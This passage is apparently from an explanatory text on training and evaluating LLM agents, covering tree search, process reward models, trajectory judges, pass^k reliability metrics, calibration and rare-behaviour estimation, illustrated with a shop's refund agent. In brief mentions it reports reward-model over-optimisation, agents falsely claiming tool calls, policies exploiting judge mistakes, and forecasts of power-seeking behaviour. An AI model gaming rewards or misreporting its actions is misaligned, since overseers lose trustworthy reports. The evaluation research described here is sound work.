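Q is the average result of the simulations that took action a, P is the policy's probability for a, N(s) is the number of visits to state s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and c sets the amount of exploration. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions with high policy probability and shrinks each time the search tries them. An older rule called UCT has a similar bonus but no policy prior, as *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) explains.

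Suppose the refund agent could simulate its cases, each simulation returned exactly the action value in the table, untried actions counted as 0, and c was 1. The first 17 simulations would go to the lookup. The lookup's score would then be 0.80 + 0.644 × √17/18, or 0.95, while the refund's would be 0.237 × √17, or 0.98, so the 18th simulation would try the refund. The search would not try escalation until after about 660 simulations. A low prior therefore delays an action for a long time, but the bonus keeps growing until the search tries it. If escalation then had a value of 0.95, most later simulations would go to it.

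*Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's exploration rate c grows slowly with the number of visits. After the opening moves of a training game, the program plays the move the search visited most. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) calls the search a policy improvement operator because it concentrates visits on the moves with the highest values. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's, so later searches start from a better prior.

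A chess program can compute the exact position that follows each move. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, points out that a language-model agent usually cannot compute the exact results of its actions, so it cannot list future states in advance. Unless developers have a simulator they can reset, the agent needs a way to evaluate actions without trying them.

### Ranking sampled candidates

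A simpler method is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy proposes N actions and a value or preference model ranks them. This method can only select actions that the policy proposed. With four samples, the refund agent has only a 12 percent chance of proposing an escalation, however high the preference model would score it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 92 samples.

In this example the limit helps the shop, because the preference model overrates escalation. The policy alone has an average return of 0.66. Ranking by preference raises it to 0.77 with four candidates but only to 0.72 with 16, because the larger set more often contains an escalation. Ranking four candidates by their true action values gives 0.80. If escalation were the best action, the same limit would hurt the shop, and a better ranking model could not fix that.

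Developers can rank single turns or whole trajectories. When they rank turns, the agent writes several possible next turns, and the software executes only the highest-ranked one. Ranking whole trajectories requires running every candidate to the end, which is harmless in a test environment. But a shop that ran four trajectories on its live payment system might pay four refunds before choosing the best trajectory.

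In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ranked whole trajectories on BFCL v4, a benchmark for calling software functions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent produced four trajectories per task, and each judge picked one from the same four.

| How the trajectory was chosen | BFCL v4 score |
|---|---|
| First of the four | 48.7 |
| At random | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-8B as judge | 49.4 |
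| Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model | 52.1 |
| RRM-32B, a generative reward model | 52.4 |
| Qwen-Max as judge | 54.2 |
| Qwen-Plus as judge | 55.1 |
| Best of the four, chosen with the official evaluator | 61.5 |

The best judge achieved about half of the possible gain over using the first trajectory, and the weakest did no better than chance. Even a perfect judge would have scored only 61.5, because none of the four trajectories was good enough on the remaining tasks.

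### AgentPRM

The same kind of score can also train the policy. GRPO gives every turn in a trajectory the same advantage, whereas a process reward model scores each step, so training can reward a correct lookup even if the agent later makes a mistake.

Choudhury's AgentPRM obtains these scores from the results of earlier runs. The state is the history of observations and actions, and the action is a complete turn, including any reasoning. Training repeats three stages:

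1. The current policy attempts the training tasks many times. For every turn, the software averages the discounted returns of all the runs that passed through the same state and took the same action.
2. A language model learns to predict these averages.
3. The policy trains to get higher predicted values, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy of the previous round.

If 20 runs begin with the same message and the same lookup, and 16 of them end correctly, the lookup's target is 0.80. The second stage uses the same loss formula as training on comparisons, but replaces the rater's label with the target and the preference probability with the predicted value. The best prediction for the lookup is therefore also 0.80. When only one run passes through a turn, the target is 0 or 1, which is correct on average but very noisy. The KL penalty uses the previous policy instead of the original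 one because the process reward model was trained on the previous policy's runs and is most accurate near them.

Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent completes household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the process reward model were both Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. Each round used 10,000 runs. The table gives success rates on games unlike those in training.

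| Policy | Alone | Best of 16 at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

With the same prompt, GPT-4o solved 65.7 percent of the games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1 percent. Neither had trained on the game, while the small policy had learned from successful examples before the first round and already nearly matched GPT-4o. The improvement between rounds is therefore better evidence for the method than the comparison with larger models. However, reinforcement learning on final outcomes alone might have achieved some of that improvement, so it is unclear how much came from scoring individual turns.

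The process reward model could also be over-optimised. In one run, success fell from 82 to 70 percent after 400 training steps while the predicted value kept rising. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement among them would reveal the problem, but all their scores kept rising too.

A process reward model can also learn from preferences between turns. For states that several runs had visited, Choudhury paired actions with clearly different average returns and trained on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with absolute values. The absolute version had a slight advantage in this comparison, because the pairwise one had to discard every state visited only once.

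The first round was slow because the policy rarely proposed better actions for the model to reward. Choudhury sped up learning by prompting the agent to explore possible strategies while it generated actions, then removing that request from the prompt for the update. This raised peak success in the first round from 73.9 to 84 percent. Starting half of the training examples from states an expert policy reached raised it to 82 percent. A shop could use the first technique to make its agent consider escalation more often during training without changing the instructions the agent uses with customers.

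A variant called InversePRM needs no outcome rewards. It learns to distinguish an expert's transitions from the agent's own by the change in estimated value from one turn to the next. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, it reached 82.8 percent after one round and 86.6 percent after two. Imitating the same demonstrations directly reached 63.4 percent, perhaps because an agent that only imitates gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

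### Step rewards from ranked trajectories

Averaging over identical states works in a game with short commands, but two customers rarely write the same message, so states in customer conversations rarely repeat. The iStar method, from *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), derives step rewards without needing repeated states. An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), called the method OPRL.

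For each task, the agent produces eight trajectories, and a program or a judge separates the good ones from the bad ones. A second language model, π_φ, then trains on good-bad pairs with the DPO loss, using the agent's latest policy, π_old, as the reference. The reward for a turn is the log-ratio between the two models:

r(s, a) = β log [π_φ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)]

A turn gets a positive reward if training on the ranked trajectories made that turn more likely. The log-ratio of a whole trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its turns, because the environment's probabilities cancel. The loss is therefore that of a Bradley-Terry model in which each trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards, as in Christiano and colleagues' work with video clips. Because the loss depends only on these sums, the model can separate the contributions of two steps only if they appear in different combinations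 across trajectories.

The method standardises the step rewards across all turns in the group, as GRPO standardises the outcomes, and adds the two results. Suppose the agent looks up an eligible order in two runs, then pays the refund in one and refuses it in the other. The log-ratios below are invented.

| Run | Turn | Log-ratio | Outcome advantage | Step advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
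| Success | Look up | +0.2 | +1 | +0.33 | +1.33 |
| Success | Refund | +0.6 | +1 | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| Failure | Look up | +0.2 | −1 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| Failure | Refuse | −1.0 | −1 | −1.67 | −2.67 |

With outcomes alone, the advantages of the two lookups would cancel out. With step rewards, the lookup has an average advantage of +0.33, and the refusal receives most of the penalty for the failed run. Multiplying every step reward by the same β would not change these advantages, because the method standardises them. β still affects how π_φ trains.

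Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a version of Sokoban with images. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME, with a reward for each token | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO, which compares actions from identical states | 84.1% | 85.9% |
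| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar clearly improved on RLOO in both tasks. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is less certain, because the difference is 2.4 points and GiGPO's results varied by 3.9 points between runs. For every method, the researchers also reported the best score on the validation tasks, so the absolute numbers are probably somewhat high. In a single-run comparison on WebShop, adding step rewards to the outcome before computing advantages gave 81.3 percent, while iStar's separate advantages gave 89.1 percent.

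iStar also works when no program can check the result. In SOTOPIA, agents pursue private social goals in conversation, and GPT-4o scores their success from 0 to 10. On hard scenarios with a Llama 3.1 model, iStar raised GRPO's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are about 2 and 7 percent of GRPO's score, not the 14 and 48 percent that Liu and colleagues report.

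The theory behind the step rewards is also weaker than it first appeared. The 2025 version included a theorem that the step rewards leave the set of optimal policies unchanged if π_φ reaches the exact optimum of its loss and the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The main argument in the 2026 version is only that the loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with a reward for each step. This equivalence does not guarantee that each step gets the right share of the credit.

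### Reagent, a reward model that writes critiques

A numerical score measures how good a trajectory was but gives the policy no guidance on how to improve it. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, train a reward model that takes a complete trajectory, without the correct answer, and produces an analysis, a short critique of the trajectory's mistakes and a score from 0 to 1. They train it first on judgements by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, and then with reinforcement learning.

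The researchers used this model in three ways. Reagent-C shows an untrained agent the critique of its first attempt and lets it try again. Reagent-R trains the agent on

R = correctness of the answer + 0.3 × score

The score adds at most 0.3 in this formula, so if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one. Reagent-U also has the agent revise each attempt after reading the critique, then compares all first and second attempts as one group. After training, the agent works without critiques.

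All versions used Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions of GAIA and on two search benchmarks.

| Agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 29.0% | 9% |
| Reagent-C, critiques without training | 25.2% | 35.5% | 15% |
| Trained without the reward model | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32% |
| Reagent-R, trained with scores | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41% |
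| Reagent-U, trained with scores and critiques | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43% |

The gain from 34.0 to 43.7 percent on GAIA is about ten questions, since this set has about a hundred. The improvement over training without the reward model was smaller on WebWalkerQA and larger on xbench. Reagent-U also has twice as many attempts in each comparison group as Reagent-R, so its advantage may not come only from the critiques. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with another method, ARPO, matched Reagent-U's GAIA score without this reward model, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARPO scored 38.8 percent.

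In tests on a maths benchmark and xbench, performance was best when the weight on the score was between 0.2 and 0.4, and fell slightly at 0.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that a higher weight makes the agent focus more on intermediate steps and less on finishing the task.

### How well judges rank trajectories

Reagent relies on a model that can judge a long trajectory from its text. Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench to test this ability. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories, and the judge has to choose the better trajectory in each pair. Both trajectories in a pair are for the same task and use the same tools.

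| Task family | Pairs | Main flaws in the rejected trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | Helping with the harmful request |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | Claiming to have used a tool without calling it |
| Complex planning | 484 | Repeating calls or completing only part of the task |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | Retrying a failed call without changing it |

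The researchers took tasks and tools from Toucan, a collection of recorded tool use, and ran several models on each task. About 70 percent of the trajectories are ordinary runs. The rest contain deliberate flaws, added by fixed rules or by a language model making small edits to good trajectories. The edits changed what the agent wrote but kept its tool calls and their results. Many rejected trajectories therefore look as long and as polished as the preferred ones.

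A panel of language models scored every trajectory from 1 to 5. The researchers paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones, discarded cases that stayed ambiguous, and kept a pair only if a separate direct comparison gave the same result. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it is only indirect evidence that the labels are right, because it compares the annotators with each other and not with the labels.

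For each kind of judge, the next table shows the range of overall accuracy and the best result in each of three categories. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Kind of judge | Models | Overall | Best on refusals | Best on error recovery | Best on hard multi-turn planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 6 | 53–69% | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 65–66% | 62% | 67% | 62% |
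| General language models | 12 | 51–70% | 85% | 75% | 69% |

No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 chose the better refusal in 85 percent of cases but scored only 46 percent on hard multi-turn planning. Qwen-Plus had the highest overall accuracy, at 70 percent, but scored 56 percent on refusals. The refusal results are imprecise because the refusal family has only 51 pairs. Qwen-Plus was also one of the models that generated the trajectories, which could have raised or lowered its score.

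The judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The decline was steepest for general language models, which read both trajectories together, while scalar models score one at a time. However, inputs over 32,000 tokens must be rare in the benchmark, since its longest single trajectory has fewer than 30,000.

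Accuracy follows a different pattern when trajectories are grouped by turns instead of tokens. Average accuracy rose from 58.5 percent for trajectories of up to 5 turns to 68.3 percent for 16 to 20 turns, then fell to 57.5 percent above 30. Many of the shortest cases involve irrelevant tools, which were difficult for most judges, so the groups differ in more than length. Above 30 turns, general language models scored 65.8 percent and scalar models 52.0 percent. General language models therefore seem to handle long conversations with short messages better than a few turns with very long tool outputs.

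An agent trained on these judgments would learn bad habits from some of the errors. Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly, and they rewarded agents for repeating the same failed call. They also missed changes in what the user wanted. If a customer first asks for a refund and then decides on an exchange, a judge might still favour the agent that paid the refund, because its calls succeeded.

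In the BFCL experiment above, judges with higher accuracy on Plan-RewardBench generally chose better trajectories. This supports using the benchmark to choose a judge for ranking, though the evidence is limited to five judges. The experiment does not show that the same judges would work well as rewards, because a policy trained on their scores can learn to exploit their mistakes.

Other benchmarks test different parts of the problem. According to Wang and colleagues, FC-RewardBench tests whether a reward model can recognise when a single tool call is correct, Agent-RewardBench covers individual steps in tasks with images, and AgentRewardBench tests whether automatic judges can evaluate complete runs by web agents.

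### What a transcript leaves out

The judges in Plan-RewardBench read recorded transcripts and cannot rerun the tools or inspect the systems the agent changed. A transcript contains only the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs.

Suppose the agent issues a refund, the payment system times out, and the agent tries again and receives a confirmation. If the first request also went through before the connection failed, the customer has received two refunds. Only the payment records show this. In the transcript, the retry looks like a successful recovery from an error, and a more capable judge reading the same transcript could at best suspect a double refund.

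A benchmark built from transcripts has the same limitation, because the models and people who label the pairs read the same text as the judge. Plan-RewardBench can test whether a judge notices that an agent's message contradicts a tool's output, but not whether the judge would notice that the output was incomplete or wrong.

Developers can avoid this problem by checking the environment directly. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the reward comes from the simulated environment, so AgentPRM's value estimates and iStar's rankings do not depend on a judge's reading of the transcript. A shop could compare its payment records before and after each test case. This would catch a double refund, but someone has to decide in advance which records to compare. If the agent also changed the customer's delivery address, a check of payments alone would miss it.

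## How consistent, predictable and safe an agent's actions are across runs

An evaluator can compare the payment records before and after a test case to see what the agent did in that run. The next run of the same case may end differently, because the agent samples its actions and rounding can change its choices even at temperature zero. The evaluator can estimate an outcome's probability, like an action's, by repeating the case many times and resetting the environment before each run.

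If the refund agent handles one request correctly in 16 of 20 runs, its estimated probability of success on that request is 80 percent, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. More runs of the same request would reduce the standard error but would not measure how well the agent handles other requests. A benchmark average is therefore uncertain both because each task gets few runs and because the benchmark contains few tasks.

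*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, and runs each agent 20 times on each task. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers resample whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 outcomes together. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has an average success rate of 46.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 43.1 to 49.4. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would narrow the interval to about one percentage point on either side of the average.

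### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k runs succeed

When the refund agent samples from its policy, it handles a case correctly with probability 0.66. Over eight independent runs, the probability that at least one is correct (pass@8) is above 99.9 percent, and the probability that all eight are correct (pass^8) is 3.6 percent. If the agent always looked up the order first, its probability of success on a single run would be 0.80 and pass^8 would be 17 percent. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

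The first measure suits tasks like programming, where software can test every attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed pass^k for work in which an agent has to be right every time. It estimates both measures from n runs with c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 instead gives 0.56, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

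This bias can be large when k is large. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 8.7 percent of Thinkingbox tasks (44 tasks), but its published pass^20 is 11.75 percent. The published figure is a plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.36 of a task passed in all 20 runs.

Agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k, as three invented agents illustrate.

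| Success probability | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success probability. If customers' requests resembled the benchmark's tasks, each agent would still fail 10% of customers. The shop could manage the agent in the last row most easily, because it could identify the requests that always fail and send them to a person.

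### Repeated runs of recent agents

In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run but only 25 percent on every one of eight runs, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2 percent, so its failures were partly concentrated on particular tasks.

The Thinkingbox results cover much newer models, some of which succeed at least once on most tasks but rarely every time.

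| Model | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second, at 46.9 percent. Astra ranked only fifth on average success, at 58.3 percent. Its pass^20 was high because it succeeded almost every time on nearly half the tasks, and its failures fell mainly on the others. With a 58.3 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002 percent.

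*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved. By that scheme, GPT-5.2 solved 9 percent of the Thinkingbox tasks consistently and 76 percent inconsistently, and never solved the other 15 percent. The proportions depend on the number of runs. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task has a 59 percent chance of succeeding in all of five runs, but only a 12 percent chance of succeeding in all of 20.

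To compare two versions of an agent, the same paper uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one version solves consistently and the other does not. Suppose an updated agent consistently solves 12 tasks that the old version didn't, but no longer consistently solves four that the old version did. If the update had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time, so the apparent improvement could be luck.

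Agents can also fail consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents attempted each multi-stage analysis task three times. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had no task that they completed correctly all three times, and the best agent did so on 11 percent of tasks. The same failures recurred across attempts, which suggests that extra runs would not help much. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, so its three attempts at any one task either all succeeded or all failed.

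A perfect record over a few runs doesn't show that an agent will almost always succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the 95 percent lower bound on the success probability at 78 percent. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended, so the test was easier than planned.

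### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency has to be measured separately from success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which earlier work had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions.

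Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of a task's runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if two differ from the other three. With only five runs, the measure overstates consistency somewhat. A task that an agent completes with probability 0.5 should score 0, but its average score over many sets of five runs is 0.2.

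Two more measures compare the actions in every pair of runs:

distributional consistency = 1 − average Jensen-Shannon divergence

sequence consistency = 1 − average (edit distance / length of the longer run)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. It is the average KL divergence of the two runs' action distributions from their midpoint, and with base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1. The edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's.

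Suppose that in one run the refund agent looks up the order, messages the customer and pays. In a second run, it messages the customer, looks up the order and pays. Both runs contain the same actions, so distributional consistency is 1. Two substitutions turn one three-action sequence into the other, so sequence consistency is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If one run were "look up, refund" and the other "look up, refuse", both measures would be 0.5.

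The researchers also measured how much cost, time and other resource use varied between runs. Their consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under altered conditions with its normal accuracy. The alterations were reworded instructions, changed data formats and tool errors injected with a probability of 20 percent. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

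Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because good ordinary behaviour could hide a rare disaster. The safety score itself can also make rare violations look minor. An agent that breaks a rule in 2 percent of runs, with an average severity of 0.5, would still get a safety score of 0.99.

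### Small gains in reliability over 24 months

Reliability rose much less than accuracy across the 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they allow for other explanations, such as the benchmarks' difficulty.

Outcome consistency remained low, even for recent models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different sequence. For the shop, this matters most when the sequence carries risk, since refunding an order before looking it up is worse than looking it up first. In other cases, a varying sequence may be harmless, and the researchers accept that open-ended creative work may not need a stable one.

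Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. On GAIA, outcomes became more consistent as tasks got harder for some models and less consistent for others. One possible reason for the increases is that an agent that always fails the hardest tasks gets a perfect consistency score on them.

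Most models handled tool errors and changed data formats well, but many had more trouble with reworded instructions. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" could therefore get a different result. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

Recent models also broke fewer of the rules for τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, and severe violations were rare. But each model had only 130 runs under normal conditions, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if those runs were independent and contained no severe violations, the true rate of severe violations could be as high as 2.3 percent.

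The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. Each agent used only one scaffold (the software loop that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results. Language models checked for safety violations and may have missed some. Agents ran at temperature zero where the software allowed it, which may make them look more reliable than they are at the temperatures that maximise their accuracy.

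The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Based on their Thinkingbox results, the newest models may have improved more than the earlier trend would suggest. However, pass^20 combines accuracy with consistency, and Thinkingbox contains different tasks, so these results are not directly comparable with the trend that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

### Token probability, action probability, correctness and stated confidence

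Four quantities could each be taken as a measure of how sure the agent is. The table gives their values for an immediate refund. The first three come from earlier examples, and the fourth, the stated confidence, is invented.

| Quantity | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.90 | How likely the model is to write the last token of the refund command, given the earlier ones |
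| Action probability | 0.24 | How often the agent issues an immediate refund in this state |
| Chance that the action is right | 0.50 | How often the case ends correctly after an immediate refund |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | What the agent answers when someone asks how likely it is to be right |

When an agent writes a command to issue a refund, the last token has a high probability because the earlier tokens have almost determined it. That probability is little evidence of whether the agent should issue the refund. The action probability, which sums over every wording and every line of reasoning that leads to a refund, measures how often the agent issues one, but that frequency doesn't determine whether a refund is right.

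To estimate the chance that an action is right, the shop needs outcomes from a checked environment or later records. The model's stated confidence is easier to obtain, but it is generated text. It can change with the wording of the question, and training can make a model sound more or less certain without improving its actions.

Token probabilities are also unreliable warnings of wrong actions, because the reasoning before an action and training on right-or-wrong rewards can both push them close to 1 even when the action is wrong. A shop that wants to block low-probability actions should first record these probabilities in test cases and compare them with the results. Rabanser and colleagues took their confidence scores from the agents' own statements, so their findings do not apply to token probabilities.

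### Calibration and discrimination

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was in its result. They measured calibration (how closely stated confidence matched actual success rates) and discrimination (how well the agent gave successes higher confidence than failures).

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped runs by stated confidence and calculated the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. They then averaged the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtracted the result from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The version used here is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

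The table compares three invented agents, each right in 80 percent of cases.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 95% on easy cases, 35% on hard ones, matching its success rates | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The agent that always answers 80 percent is perfectly calibrated but gives the shop no way to choose which cases a person should check. The overconfident agent would be more useful, because the shop could catch every mistake by reviewing the cases with confidence below 99 percent. Yet the overconfident agent has the lowest Brier score of the three. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for predictability, so their overall reliability score could rank these agents in the wrong order for this purpose.

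The Brier score can also rise just because an agent becomes more accurate. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time and always states 99 percent confidence scores 0.99, even though its stated confidence does not distinguish its successes from its failures.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent's average confidence has therefore become more trustworthy, but on tasks like those in GAIA, its confidence in an answer may still be a poor guide to whether that answer needs checking.

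Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong and the agent gives the right answer with 95 percent confidence, the software records a confident failure. When the researchers limited τ-bench to the 26 verified tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, mainly because calibration improved.

The agents in this study rated their confidence only after finishing a task. A shop could still use that rating to hold back a written answer, but not to stop a refund the agent has already paid. For refunds, it would need the rating before the payment, when the agent has less information and its estimate might be less accurate.

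### Actions too rare to count

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests and never sees its agent pay a customer twice. By the 3/N rule, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of double payments is about 0.3 percent. An agent that handles 100,000 cases a day could make up to about 300 double payments daily without contradicting the test results.

If the true rate is one in a million, a test with 1,000 runs has only a 0.1 percent chance of including a double payment. The shop would need about 3 million runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Ten million runs would produce ten on average, but the count would usually fall between 4 and 17, so the estimated rate would still be quite uncertain.

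These calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the cases the agent will meet. Red teamers' test cases don't, because they deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They can find failures much faster than random testing, but the share of their prompts that cause a failure is not the rate at which ordinary customers would encounter it.

If an evaluator alters a policy to make a rare harmful action more frequent, importance ratios can sometimes recover the action's original rate. Suppose the agent takes the action with probability 0.0001 in a certain state, and the altered policy takes it with probability 0.1. About 100 of 1,000 runs will then contain the action. Each case is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 0.1 cases per 1,000 runs, which matches the original rate. Without the alteration, the evaluator would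 need about a million runs to see 100 cases. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and its estimates can be very noisy for long trajectories.

### Forecasting and conditional sampling

Researchers can extrapolate from smaller probabilities instead of counting rare actions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query makes the model produce a target behaviour. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set.

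As a simplified illustration, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million attempts, the worst of 1,000 once in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 10,000. If the pattern continued, the worst of 10 million queries would produce it once in ten attempts. An evaluator could therefore predict a serious problem from tests in which the behaviour never occurred. When the target is a particular string, the evaluator can multiply its token probabilities to calculate the probability of eliciting it, even when that probability is far too small to measure by sampling.

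Jones and colleagues report successfully forecasting behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast depends on the tested queries coming from the same population as the later ones. If one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour half the time, and no other query triggers it, a sample of 1,000 queries has about a 90 percent chance of not including the phrase and so giving no sign of the danger.

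RareTrap, the method of Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, divides a rare event into several more common ones. It needs a measure of severity, such as the length of a response, and works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random prompts, send them to the model and measure the severity of its responses.
2. Keep a fixed share of the prompts, those with the most severe responses, and use the lowest severity among them as a threshold.
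3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts to produce a new set, accepting only changes that leave the response at or above the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until enough responses reach the target severity, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

For example, suppose each of three rounds keeps the top 10 percent, and 25 of the 100 prompts in the last set reach the target. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.00025. This estimate requires roughly 400 responses, while 400 ordinary samples would contain an average of 0.1 cases that reach the target.

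To create each random prompt, the software draws a short list of numbers from a fixed normal distribution and converts it into tokens, using the token vectors of a separate language model. Step 3 makes its small changes to these numbers. RareTrap doesn't use the internals of the model under test, so it also works on commercial models.

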